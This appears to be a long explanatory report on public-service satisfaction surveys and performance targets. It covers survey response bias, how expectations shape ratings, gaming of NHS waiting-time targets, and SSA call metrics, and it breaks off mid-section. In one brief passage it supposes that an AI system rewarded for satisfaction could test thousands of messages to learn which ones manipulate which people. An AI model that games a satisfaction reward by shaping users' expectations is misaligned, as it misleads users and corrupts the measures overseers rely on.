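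Suppose that 80% of the parents at a school are satisfied, and that 60% of satisfied parents answer the survey but only 30% of the others do. Out of every 100 parents, 48 satisfied and 6 dissatisfied parents reply, so the school reports 89% satisfaction, which is 9 points too high. The next year the school gets worse and only 60% of parents are satisfied. At the same response rates, 36 satisfied and 12 dissatisfied parents reply, and the school reports 75%. The reported figure fell by only 14 points when real satisfaction fell by 20.

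In this example the response rate and the score fall together. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same pattern in New York, where schools that heard from more parents than the year before also tended to report higher satisfaction. There might be another explanation; for example, a school might have persuaded its keenest parents to fill in the form. In either case, an official who compares two schools' scores should also compare their response rates, which averaged 43% for parents in Favero's data.

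A low response rate does not bias a survey if the people who don't reply feel the same as those who do, but the replies alone don't show whether this is true. Researchers can check by telephoning a sample of the people who didn't reply, or try to correct for uneven response by giving more weight to groups who reply less often. Weighting works only if, for example, the poor parents who reply think much like the poor parents who don't. It cannot correct for leaving out people the survey never tries to reach, such as callers who deal only with an automated system.

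People with less money and education are less likely to take part in politics, and Larsen was concerned that satisfaction surveys might leave them out too. He and two colleagues ran a field experiment with parents of bilingual children in Denmark. Involving these parents in providing the service made them more likely to answer an official satisfaction survey, but apparently no more likely to vote in a local election. So agencies can reach some of the people these surveys miss, but it takes more work than sending a reminder.

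Satisfaction scores also depend on who is surveyed. Parents generally think better of schools than other adults do. They also know more about the schools, but other adults help pay for them too. In 2016 New York's school survey drew more than a million responses from parents, pupils and teachers, and their high marks contrasted with public polling, as Gotham Gazette's *DOE School Survey Shows High Marks, Contrasts with Public Polling* noted.

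### Answers from chatbots

Most of the studies of city services and schools date from before 2013, and none concerns an AI system. A chatbot seems a hard case for satisfaction scores because its accuracy is hard to judge, even though its manner is easy to judge. Shekar and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some by doctors and some by a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers into more and less accurate ones. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors, and they rated even the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness.

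Participants were judging written answers that had no consequences for them. Someone who follows wrong advice about a benefit may find out when the payment does not arrive, and would then give a lower rating, but by that time the survey has usually closed. GOV.UK Chat's surveys were too small to show whether users noticed when its accuracy improved. The Government Digital Service could find out by measuring satisfaction among the people who received the answers that its staff score, and measuring it again a month later.

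### What officials can infer from a score

Satisfaction scores are decent evidence of quality for things people observe directly, such as street cleaning or the time spent in a queue. If satisfaction with clean streets drops in one district and holds steady in the others, the city has good reason to send an inspector there. An 80% satisfaction rate is weaker evidence that the city's streets are clean, because the studies support comparisons between places far better than claims about overall quality.

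For medical treatment, fire protection, tax decisions or legal advice, a high score shows little more than that people felt well treated. Feeling well treated matters, especially in a hospital, where being listened to may help a patient recover. But an agency that wants to know whether its decisions are right has to check a sample of cases. A sudden fall in the score still deserves attention, because although Stipak argued that people overlook ordinary variation in quality, most would notice a collapse.

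Voters who rely on the wrong kind of evidence can misjudge officials. Larsen quotes a 1992 book by Lyons, Lowery and DeHoog, who worried that dissatisfied citizens might punish officials who had done nothing wrong, and that satisfied citizens might "reward an official when he or she really is a rascal".

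## Can satisfaction rise without better service?

A satisfaction score can rise while the service stays the same, because people judge a service partly by what they expected of it. A driver who expects to wait two hours at the licensing office and waits one may be more satisfied than a driver who expects to wait ten minutes and waits thirty. An official who wants a higher score could shorten the queue or, more cheaply, persuade drivers to expect a longer one. The second approach would be preference shaping, which means changing what people want or expect so that they are easier to satisfy. Experiments suggest that this is harder than it sounds, and that agencies have easier ways to raise a score, some of them harmless.

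### How expectations affect satisfaction

The expectancy-disconfirmation model is the theory that satisfaction depends on how a service compares with what the person expected, as well as on how good it seemed. Marketing researchers developed it to explain how customers judge products, and Van Ryzin applied it to public services in his 2004 survey of New Yorkers. "Disconfirmation" is the gap between what people got and what they expected, and it is positive when the service was better than they expected. A simple version of the model is:

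S = aP + b(P − E) + cE

S is satisfaction, P is how good the service seemed and E is how good the person expected it to be, all measured on the same scale. The number a is the effect of good service regardless of expectations, b is the effect of service being better or worse than expected, and c is the direct effect of expectations on the rating. For example, a patient who has always heard that a hospital is excellent may rate her stay highly because of its reputation.

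Suppose that a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1. These values are invented, but they show how the model works:

| Source of the change in satisfaction | Service seems 5 points better | People expect 5 points less |
|---|---|---|
| How good the service seemed (a) | +2.0 | 0 |
| Surprise (b) | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Direct influence of expectations (c) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | +4.5 | +2.0 |

Lowering expectations raises satisfaction less than making the service seem better by the same number of points, but it may be much cheaper. If making the service seem five points better would cost £1 million, an official who cared only about the score should instead lower expectations by five points whenever that cost less than about £444,000.

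Rearranging the equation gives S = (a + b)P + (c − b)E, which is 0.9P − 0.4E in this example. So lowering expectations raises satisfaction only if b is larger than c, meaning that surprise matters more than reputation. This assumes that people who expect less still see the service in the same way. But a patient who has heard that a hospital is bad may be more likely to notice the peeling paint. In this example, satisfaction would fall if each one-point drop in expectations lowered the perceived quality of the service by more than 0.44 points.

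### What surveys and experiments find

Most surveys support the model. A 2022 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues pooled 17 public administration studies and largely confirmed the model's predictions, although the results may depend on the methods researchers chose.

The surveys are less convincing than they look, partly because P − E contains P. Even if satisfaction depended only on how good the service seemed, it would still be correlated with the gap, P − E. Researchers also can't estimate a, b and c separately from S, P and E alone. For example, a = 0.9, b = 0 and c = −0.4 also give 0.9P − 0.4E, without any effect of surprise. Researchers can get around this by asking people directly whether the service was better or worse than they expected. Van Ryzin tried both methods with a national online panel in *Testing the expectancy disconfirmation model of citizen satisfaction with local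 government* (2006). The model held when he subtracted the expectation rating from the performance rating, but not when he asked people about the gap.

Van Ryzin, in *Citizen expectations and government performance*, tested whether changing people's expectations changes their satisfaction. The experiment randomly divided about 1,000 people into four groups. Half the people read an official statement from an imaginary city that budget cuts might leave its streets dirtier than they expected, and half read that the city would keep up its usual high standards. Each person then saw a photograph of either a fairly clean street or a slightly littered one. The cleaner street made people more satisfied, but which statement they read made no significant difference.

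The statement did change what people expected. Those who read the gloomy version rated their expectations at 3.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.61 for the others. If expectations had the same effect as in the worked example, the 0.86 difference should have changed satisfaction by about a third of a point. With around 500 people reading each statement, a change of that size would probably have been detectable. Van Ryzin suspects that surveys overstate the effect of expectations because people who like government tend to give high answers to every question about it.

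Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu (2017), in *Reconsidering the expectancy disconfirmation model*, repeated the experiment three times with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for pay. In a close copy with 309 people, those who read the optimistic statement were slightly more satisfied. Among people who saw the clean street, satisfaction averaged 4.92 out of 7 after the optimistic statement and 4.57 after the gloomy one. In a version with more extreme statements and photographs, raising expectations also increased satisfaction modestly, but the photographs had a much larger effect.

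The researchers concluded that they had found no disconfirmation, because the effect of the photograph did not depend on which statement people had read. But the simple model doesn't predict that it would, since in 0.9P − 0.4E lower expectations add the same amount to satisfaction whether the street is clean or dirty. The experiments therefore cannot rule out an effect of surprise, but they suggest that reputation matters at least as much, so lowering expectations would not raise satisfaction overall.

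Their third experiment, with 165 people, reversed the order. Participants saw the photograph first and then read the statement, which the city had supposedly released two months earlier. People who saw the clean street rated their satisfaction at 5.71 after the optimistic statement and 3.83 after the gloomy one. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu suggest that people used the statement to interpret what they had already seen, although they admit that this is speculation. They advise officials not to lower expectations, and add that raising them may improve people's views of government. This is somewhat worrying, since a mayor could then get a higher score by boasting about clean streets without cleaning them.

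The basic result has held up elsewhere. Filtenborg, Gaardboe and Sigsgaard-Rasmussen (2017), in *Experimental replication*, ran a similar experiment about schools and libraries with 1,425 Danes. Like Van Ryzin, they found no sign that people compared the service with their expectations, but expectations did influence satisfaction directly. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022) ran their study in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, and their paper, *A replication of "an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory"*, also supported Van Ryzin's findings.

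A reasonable objection to all these null results is Favero and Kim's argument that researchers often measure expectations badly and do not separate what people think will happen from what they think should happen. A resident might expect the council to miss her bins next week and still believe it ought to collect them. Hjortskov found that people interpret questions about expectations very differently, so an average of 3.75 may combine answers to several different questions.

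### Promising a longer wait

Lowering expectations may work better for waiting times, because people can easily compare the days they expected to wait with the days they waited. In *Experimental evidence on the determinants of citizens' expectations toward public services*, Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues asked 2,438 Italians to imagine applying for an electronic identity card. Some read that the wait in their town was much longer than in most other towns, or much longer than most people thought it should be. Others read that it was much shorter. On average, people who read that the wait was long expected it to take about 31 days, compared with 27 for the others. The researchers then told each person that the actual wait was either 27 or 55 days and asked how satisfied they would be on a scale from 0 to 10. Both waits were based on real figures from Milan.

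People who were told the wait was 27 days were 1.17 points more satisfied than those who were told it was 55. Satisfaction was also 0.06 points higher for every extra day people had expected to wait. At that rate, the message about long waits would add about a quarter of a point, or about a fifth of the benefit of halving the wait, and the town would only have to add a sentence to its website.

That estimate is probably too high. The researchers assigned the message at random, but most of the differences in people's expectations had other causes. An easygoing person may expect long waits and also forgive them. In a repeat of the experiment with 538 people, the researchers also asked how many days would be acceptable. After they allowed for the answers, an extra day of expected waiting added about 0.03 points to satisfaction, compared with 0.07 before.

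Bellé and colleagues also found that an irrelevant number could affect expectations. They showed people the number 500 on a screen for ten seconds, then asked how long an imaginary town would take to process applications. The average answer was 50 days, compared with 11 among people who saw a blank screen. But the difference arose because some people answered 500, so it may reflect careless answers more than how citizens form expectations.

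### Expecting less and accepting less

A government that wanted an undemanding public would have to lower both the service people expect to get and the service they think they are owed. James (2011), in *Managing Citizens' Expectations of Public Service Performance*, ran a field experiment on local government. People expected more from a service when they learned that it had done well and less when they learned that it had done badly, and bad news had the larger effect. Neither kind of news detectably changed how well people thought the service should perform. James inferred that bad service is more likely to make people dissatisfied and provoke a response than to teach them to put up with it.

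This is the most encouraging finding for anyone who worries about preference shaping, especially since recent studies suggest that satisfaction follows people's standards more closely than their predictions. But it may not hold in every case. Favero and Kim changed both standards and predictions by telling people how a service had performed in the past or how it performed elsewhere.

Expectations also seem to last. Hjortskov (the Larsen who studied Danish parents' survey responses) used surveys of the same Danish parents in 2011 and 2013 for *Citizen Expectations and Satisfaction Over Time* (2019). Parents' earlier expectations of schools had a large and consistent influence on their later expectations, while their earlier satisfaction had only a small one. An agency that pleases people by beating their low expectations may therefore face slightly higher expectations next time. *A dynamic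 study of citizen satisfaction* (2024), which surveyed 654 people in Hong Kong four times, found that the effect of expectations on satisfaction could be modest and temporary.

These studies suggest that a government is unlikely to raise its scores much with a few gloomy announcements, but they are weaker evidence about what happens over decades. If people's expectations barely change in two years, officials can't quickly lower them, but people who have already given up on a service may also be slow to realize they could ask for more. The experiments also gave everyone in a group the same single message, whereas an AI system rewarded for satisfaction could try thousands of messages and learn which ones work on which people.

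### Changing the survey

Changing the survey may be an easier way to raise a score. Van de Walle and Van Ryzin found in 2011 that people rated public services overall lower if they had already answered questions about particular services. Someone who has just been asked about potholes, libraries and bins presumably has more complaints in mind. A council could therefore get a higher overall rating by asking for it first. OMB's survey asks people to rate their trust before asking for reasons, which might raise scores slightly, but the order is at least the same for every agency.

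Earlier questions in a survey can also affect ratings of unrelated services. *Priming and Context Effects in Citizen Satisfaction Surveys* (2017) reports two experiments in which positively worded questions about the police changed how people rated other local services. If a council added such questions to this year's survey, comparing its ratings with last year's could be misleading, even if nobody meant to influence them.

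The timing of a survey matters too. Suppose 100 people telephone a benefits office and 90 are pleased with the call, but a month later 25 of those 90 discover that the advice was wrong and they will get no money. A survey on the day of the call would show 90% satisfaction, while one a month later might show 65%. An agency can have an honest reason to survey early, since callers will remember more clearly whether the clerk was polite, but doing so gives it a higher score for the same advice.

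An agency can also influence people after they have used the service but before they rate it. In the experiment where people saw the street first, the optimistic statement raised satisfaction with the clean street by nearly two points out of seven. A passport office could try the same thing by emailing applicants "We are proud of our fast, friendly service" before surveying them. The effect may not be as large for a real service, since people know more about a passport they waited for than about a photograph of a street. An agency could easily test this by sending the email to half of its applicants and surveying them all.

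Officials can make the same result look better by choosing how to publish it. Olsen's *Citizen (Dis)satisfaction* (2015) describes two experiments in which a nationally representative sample of Danes evaluated hospitals. People who read that 10% of patients were dissatisfied had a worse opinion of the hospital services than people who read that 90% were satisfied, although the figures mean the same thing. This seems to be partly because bad news has more influence than good news. The effect was smaller among people who had worked in a hospital or had already seen satisfaction rates.

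The choice of figure matters even more when some people answer "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied". If 60% of patients are satisfied, 30% are neutral and 10% are dissatisfied, the hospital can truthfully report either that 60% are satisfied or that 10% are dissatisfied, and the second sounds much better. The next year it can switch to whichever figure has improved. Agencies should publish all three figures every year, which costs almost nothing.

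### Showing people the work

People can also become more satisfied when they learn about good service they had not noticed. Most residents never see a repair crew fill a pothole at night, so they may think nobody is doing anything. In *Surfacing the Submerged State with Operational Transparency in Government Services*, Boston-area residents used a website about problems the public had reported, such as potholes and broken streetlights. Some saw only the numbers of new, open and recently closed requests, while others saw the requests on an interactive map, with details and pictures of the work.

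Buell, Porter and Norton (2021), in *Surfacing the Submerged State*, concluded from three studies that showing people the work government does increases their trust in government and their engagement with it. One study used data from a mobile app through which Boston residents report problems. Users who received photographs of the city dealing with their requests later submitted 60% more requests than users who did not. The photographs might not explain all of the difference if, for example, the city sent more of them to people with a certain kind of problem.

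The extra requests are a good sign. Residents who saw that reporting a pothole could get it fixed apparently became more willing to report another. If the photographs had only made people happier, residents might have reported less. City officials who wanted fewer complaints might not be pleased, but the extra reports would help the city find its mistakes.

However, showing the work does not prove that the city is doing it well. Photographs of ten repaired streetlights may convince people that the city is efficient even if it has ignored 200 others. Boston's map was better because it showed requests, not just successes. Residents could look up their own street and see whether anyone had come.

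### Informing people or manipulating them

An agency can hardly avoid influencing expectations, since it has to tell people something about how long they will wait. One way to separate information from manipulation is to ask whether the message gives people a more accurate idea of the service and of what they can do when it fails. By this test, a message is manipulative if it raises the score by giving people a less accurate idea or by hiding something that would have changed their answer.

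Agencies can test whether a message that raises satisfaction also leaves people better informed. A passport office could send a new message to half of its applicants, chosen at random, and later ask both groups how satisfied they were, how long passports usually take and how to challenge a refusal. If the people who got the message were happier and gave more accurate answers, the office could reasonably keep using it. If they were happier but knew less, the office should withdraw it.

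The Italian identity card example shows why it matters whether a message is true. People who read that the wait was short expected 27 days, and those who read that it was long expected 31. If the real wait was 27 days, the message about a long wait misled people. But if it was 55 days, the same message brought their expectations slightly closer to the truth, and the town would have been right to send it even if it also raised satisfaction scores.

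An office that takes eight weeks to issue a passport should say so, even though some applicants may be pleasantly surprised when theirs arrives in seven. An office that takes five weeks but tells everyone to expect ten is manipulating them. Besides making the satisfaction score misleading, the false estimate might lead someone to cancel a trip or pay extra for faster service that she did not need.

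Accurate statements can also mislead. Suppose the law gives a benefits office eight weeks to decide a claim and the office takes twelve. If its website says only that claims take about twelve weeks, applicants will know what to expect but not that the office is breaking the law. They might give the office a decent rating for finishing in eleven. The test therefore has to include questions about people's rights as well as about the service.

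Politicians can legitimately try to change what residents expect. A mayor who honestly believes that residents expect too much, and that the city can't afford to collect rubbish every week, can say so in public, give the figures and let her opponents answer. Residents who then accept a fortnightly collection have changed their standards for reasons they can examine. They can't examine the reasons if the council hides the cost or reorders its survey questions to get a better rating.

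People may give higher ratings to a friendly clerk without knowing why, but that alone doesn't make politeness manipulative. Being treated politely is part of what people want from a service, and it usually doesn't leave them with false beliefs. It becomes manipulation when it distracts someone from a wrong decision, for example if a clerk cheerfully but wrongly refuses a claim and doesn't mention the right to appeal.

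The test works less well for people who have given up on a service without being misled. A resident who correctly expects the council not to answer the telephone may still give it a tolerable score because she no longer cares. To find out what she thinks of the service, researchers would have to ask her what the council ought to do. A published standard, such as a promise to answer calls within ten minutes, would also help, because she could cite it in a complaint even after she had stopped expecting an answer.

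## What do officials do when a target carries rewards and penalties?

Most officials want the service to be good, and if nothing depends on its satisfaction score, they have little reason to raise the score with something like a flattering email. A manager who could lose her job over the score has a strong reason to do so. In the early 2000s, the government put managers in England's National Health Service (NHS) in roughly that position over waiting times. Hospitals and ambulance services reported much shorter waits, but some also falsified their records. At one hospital, 25 patients lost their sight after staff postponed appointments that the target did not cover.

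### Why a reward draws effort from other work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used an economic model to show how rewarding one part of a job can make the whole job worse. Suppose a benefits clerk is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and does not mind how she divides them. Her manager asks her to spend 20 hours answering calls and 20 checking decisions. He can count the calls but cannot tell how carefully she checks. If he then offers a bonus for each call, checking is still as tiring as answering calls but pays less, so she spends all her hours on calls. She may even work longer and answer more calls than before, but the decisions go unchecked.

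Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when a job is worth nothing without its unmeasured part, the employer does best to pay a fixed salary and no bonus, even if the measure is perfectly accurate. They thought this might explain why home renovators are rarely offered a bonus for finishing on time, since a builder in a hurry could skimp on details the owner cannot easily check. The result depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus, which seems a fair assumption about most nurses and clerks.

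Usually the two tasks compete only in part. If the measure is exact, the best bonus is then:

b = v − d × u

The best bonus for one more unit of measured work is the value of that unit minus the value of the unmeasured work staff drop to do it. For example, a clerk's calls might be measured but not the checks they make. If an extra call is worth £10, an extra check is worth £8 and each extra call means half a check fewer, the best bonus is £6 per call. If each extra call means one and a quarter fewer checks, the best bonus is zero. But some tasks help each other. If taking more calls taught the clerk to spot mistakes, so that each extra call led to a quarter of a check more, the best bonus would rise to £12. When luck affects the measure, the bonus should be smaller, because people dislike pay that depends on luck.

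An employer can also split tasks between workers, paying one clerk for each call and another a fixed salary to check decisions. That is harder with the head of a hospital, who is responsible for everything in it.

The clerk in this example is honest and merely does the work that pays, but others cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography pupils answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her performance rating.

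### Three kinds of gaming

The Soviet Union set targets for its factories for about sixty years, and the managers became good at gaming them. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) took three kinds of gaming from that history and looked for them in the English NHS.

A ratchet effect occurs when officials base next year's target on this year's result, which gives managers a reason to hold back. Suppose a passport office takes ten weeks to issue a passport and could do it in six. If the government sets each year's target one week below the previous year's result, a manager who goes straight to six weeks will fail the next year, when the target is five, while one who cuts a week at a time will meet the target four years running. The economist Alec Nove wrote of Soviet industry that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

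A threshold effect is the crowding of results around the target. A hospital with eleven-month waits has to improve to meet a nine-month limit, but one that treats everybody within three months gets no credit for it and can let its waits grow. A single national target encourages this crowding, while separate targets based on each hospital's past results encourage hospitals to hold back, so the government can't easily avoid both effects.

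Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something important that it leaves out, as the clerk did when she stopped checking decisions. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, about a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. To meet it, many surgeries would not book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. A patient who wanted to see her doctor the following Thursday had to ring again on Tuesday or Wednesday. Bevan and Hood also count falsified records as output distortion.

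### Targets in the English health service

From 2001 the Department of Health gave each NHS organisation in England an annual star rating, a single score based on about 50 targets, a few of which counted most. It published the ratings, and managers whose organisations did badly could lose their jobs. Critics and academics called the system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt it.

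From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some still reached only about 40% of them in that time. After this became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

The Commission for Health Improvement, the health inspectorate of the time, then looked at how many calls each service had answered at each minute of response time. Normally the numbers fall fairly smoothly after the first few minutes. In some services they jumped just before eight minutes and dropped just after. The inspectors found evidence that a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

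Altering a small share of records can noticeably improve a reported result. Suppose an ambulance service answers 1,000 calls, reaching 700 within eight minutes, or 70%, and another 80 in the minute after that. If a clerk changes 50 of those 80 times to just under eight minutes, the service reports 75%, although no patient has been reached any sooner. The changes would leave a spike in the records just below eight minutes, which faster driving probably would not, because it would shorten journeys of every length.

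Services could also gain by choosing which calls counted. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and emergencies are very unlikely to have differed that much across England. Some services reportedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes. This improved the average but left rural patients waiting longer.

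In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency. By spring 2004, only 5.3% did, although more people were coming. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that patients were more satisfied when they spent less time there.

In 2004–05 official figures showed 96% of patients leaving emergency departments within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said that they had. Patients may misremember, and they may start counting earlier than the hospital does. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which could leave other emergencies without an ambulance. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Some hospitals also moved trolleys into hallways and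 classed them as beds to meet a related rule that patients must get a bed within 12 hours of admission.

Doctors also seem to have made many decisions with the four-hour deadline in mind. The King's Fund, a health think tank, cited a 2009 analysis of patients who left A&E in the last ten minutes before the deadline. Hospitals admitted 66% of them to a ward, compared with 21% of all A&E patients. Difficult cases take longer and are more likely to need a bed, which explains some of the difference. But doctors could also admit patients simply to meet the deadline.

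The government set a maximum wait for planned operations and lowered it in steps, to 12 months by March 2003 and nine months by March 2004. According to official figures, almost nobody on the list in England had waited longer than 12 months by March 2003, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine hospital trusts (NHS bodies that run one or more hospitals) had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some staff had followed the wrong procedure, but others seem to have manipulated the figures deliberately. In five of the nine cases, the problem came out only because outsiders pressed for answers. In 2002 the Audit Commission, another public auditor, spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

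A major hospital had a target that covered new eye appointments but not follow-ups, and it met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. Clinical incident forms filled in by staff showed that 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. A parliamentary committee reported the case in 2003, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

The share of organisations caught gaming in these inquiries ranged from 7% to 33%, but the true rate is unknown because nobody checked the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers had little reason to look hard for bad results, because they wanted good ones as much as hospital managers did. Soviet supervisors similarly went along with gaming because they were judged on the same figures as the factories.

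### Evidence that the targets worked

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England to test whether the four-hour A&E target led to gaming or to effort substitution, meaning the neglect of work that nobody measures. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and the study found no evidence of any of the side effects that critics had predicted. A study of every trust could miss serious harm at one hospital, but it would have had a good chance of detecting general damage to other care.

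*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) covers 24.7 million visits to A&E between 2011 and 2013. By then, a hospital that missed the target in a given week had to pay about $300 for each patient who stayed more than four hours, over twice what it earned from an average visit. The number of patients leaving A&E rose sharply just before the four-hour mark. The economists estimated the pattern without the target by drawing a smooth curve through the waits well away from the deadline, then compared it with the actual pattern.

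Gruber and colleagues found that the target cut waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected, a figure they revised to 21 minutes in 2019. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted about 12% more of these patients to wards, where the extra patients received little treatment. Many of these admissions were apparently made to meet the target, and they raised the cost of inpatient care by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14%, or about four fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients affected. The reduction shrank to 3% after a year. The fall in deaths was largest for patients with the most serious conditions. Their waits fell most but their admissions rose no more than those of other patients, so quicker treatment probably saved the lives.

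The spike at four hours need not mean that hospitals altered their records, as the ambulance services did. Nearly a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points and were penalized, which would be odd if they could easily change a few recorded times. Admissions and costs also jumped at the deadline, and falsified times would not explain that.

The estimate of lives saved depends on the assumption that the patients whom doctors hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have waited longer than four hours. If doctors had picked the healthier ones, deaths would have looked lower even if the target had saved no one. Gruber and colleagues found no difference in the patients' ages or in whether they came by ambulance, though the hurried patients were half a percentage point more likely to be women. The economists couldn't check everything a doctor sees,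 but these tests make the assumption more believable.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares waits for planned operations in England and Scotland, which had similar trends in waiting times before their health services diverged in 1999. Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days after the targets were introduced. The 90th percentile, the wait that only one patient in ten exceeds, fell by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, and they did not treat fewer emergencies or send patients home sooner.

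Propper and colleagues found no sign that care got worse. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and deaths after heart attacks fell by 2.1 points. The targets may not explain all of the decline, since other things also changed in England after 1999. Among English hospitals, those under more pressure from the target had neither more nor fewer deaths.

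OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* summarises less favourable research by the health economist Graham Cookson. He agrees that the targets reduced waits but finds that other measures of quality got worse, such as how often patients had to return to hospital after going home. A hospital might keep more patients alive and still discharge some too early, so his result doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on deaths.

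### When targets help

Even the researchers who documented the gaming did not want to abolish targets. In papers that were both titled *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) answered no and Gubb (2009) answered yes. Bevan argued that targets had brought real improvements in care. Gubb argued that the health service's worst problems were poor communication, leadership and teamwork, and that targets had made these worse.

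Bevan has the stronger argument on waiting. Long waits in A&E are dangerous in themselves, so a hospital that really shortens them helps patients even if its managers only wanted to keep their jobs. In the multitask model's terms, treating people sooner and treating them well seem to go together in an emergency, so a reward for speed can improve both. For the eye patients, the two competed because every new appointment took a slot from someone who needed a follow-up.

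Propper and colleagues offer other reasons for the success with planned operations. Almost everyone agreed that waits were too long, so staff may have been glad to work towards the target. The government announced the limits years in advance, which gave hospitals time to reorganise, and it gave the NHS more money. Medical Xpress (2023) reported a warning that when resources fall short, for example when more patients need treatment than a hospital can treat, managers demand unsustainable amounts of work from staff or game the target, and officials respond with more and more complicated rules.

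Bevan and Hood recommend an independent body to audit the data, inspectors who visit hospitals and talk to staff, and some uncertainty about what officials will check and when. They compare this uncertainty to that of drivers who may know where speed cameras are, but not which ones work or what speed triggers them. Checks like these also protect honest managers, who otherwise see rivals rewarded for cheating and may learn to do the same.

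### Removing people from the waiting list

The NHS standard for planned treatment is that at least 92% of people on the waiting list should have been waiting for no more than 18 weeks. In 2025 and 2026 a dispute arose over validation, which means checking the list and removing entries that should not be there, such as duplicates and people who have died or had their operation privately. Hospitals can't plan properly with a list full of such errors. But critics object that removing people shortens the list without treating anybody, and that ministers who have promised shorter lists may present the result as extra treatment.

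Removing people from a waiting list can both correct a hospital's score and inflate it, as some invented figures show. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 people on its list, of whom 600 have waited less than 18 weeks, so its score is 60%. It removes 100 people who have waited longer, and the score rises to 67%. If 80 of those removals corrected errors, the true score was 65% from the start. The new figure is more accurate than the old one, but the hospital has not treated anybody, and it has wrongly dropped 20 people who still need treatment.

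The older evidence suggests that waiting-time targets affect how many people hospitals remove from their waiting lists. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its patients who would break the limit unless it treated them within three months. For each extra percentage point, hospitals removed nearly 3% more people from their lists and temporarily suspended about 2% more, whose waiting time then stopped counting. They thought this was probably better list management, or too rare to harm patients overall. But their measures of quality covered only treated patients, so they could not tell what happened to the people who had been removed.

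The NHS could telephone a random sample of the people it has removed from the waiting list and ask whether they still need treatment. It could also publish removals separately from treatments each month, so that voters could see how much of any fall in the list came from treatment. It should not reward hospitals for removing more people, because that would encourage them to drop a patient who misses one text message. If it wants to pay for validation, it should pay for each record checked, whatever the result.

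### When the target is a satisfaction score

All these targets measured events that happened whether or not anybody recorded them. The ambulance arrived at a particular minute, and a clerk who wrote down a different one was lying. A satisfaction score records only the citizen's own judgement. If an official's bonus depends on the score, he has to influence that judgement, and he can do so without falsifying anything, because the citizen honestly gives the five out of five that he reports.

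A manager rewarded for satisfaction scores will do some good. Patients liked spending less time in A&E, so he would have a reason to shorten the wait. But he would also have a reason to work on whatever people notice and neglect what they don't, such as whether a decision was right. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when employees can waste effort manipulating a measure, the employer has to weigh that waste against the genuine work the reward produces. This is a reason to attach smaller rewards to satisfaction scores than to waiting times.

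Officials could also focus on people whose ratings fall just below a threshold. If a trust score counts only fours and fives, an office gains by winning over people who would have given it a three. It gains nothing by raising someone's rating from a one to a two, even though that may be the person it has treated worst.

Rewarding high satisfaction scores would also make surveys less useful for checking official figures. The survey of A&E patients could be used to check the official times because it gave patients' own accounts of visits that hospitals had timed. If managers' jobs had depended on the survey, staff would have had a reason to influence patients' answers, perhaps by telling them as they left how quickly they had been seen.

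Victims of other kinds of gaming often know that something is wrong. The eye patients knew they were losing their sight, and a man left in an ambulance outside a hospital knows he is still waiting to be let in. But when a clerk wrongly refuses a woman a benefit and is so kind about it that she thanks him, she does not know she has a reason to complain.

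## What did Social Security's telephone figures leave out?

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits to about 74 million Americans, reported that by September 2025 it was answering calls to its national helpline in seven minutes on average. This average left out the time people spent waiting for a callback and the calls that ended before anyone helped. Most people who spoke to an employee that month had probably waited much longer than seven minutes. Nobody appears to have falsified records, as some English ambulance services did, and auditors who checked the figures against SSA's telephone data found them accurate.

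### How a callback becomes a wait of zero

SSA's main telephone figure, the average speed of answer, leaves out the time callers spend waiting for a callback. When a caller asks the automated system for an employee and the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers to call back while keeping the caller's place in the queue. If the caller refuses and holds for 40 minutes, SSA records 40 minutes. If the caller accepts at once, SSA records zero, even if the callback comes two hours later. If the caller holds for 20 minutes and then accepts a second offer, SSA records 20 minutes.

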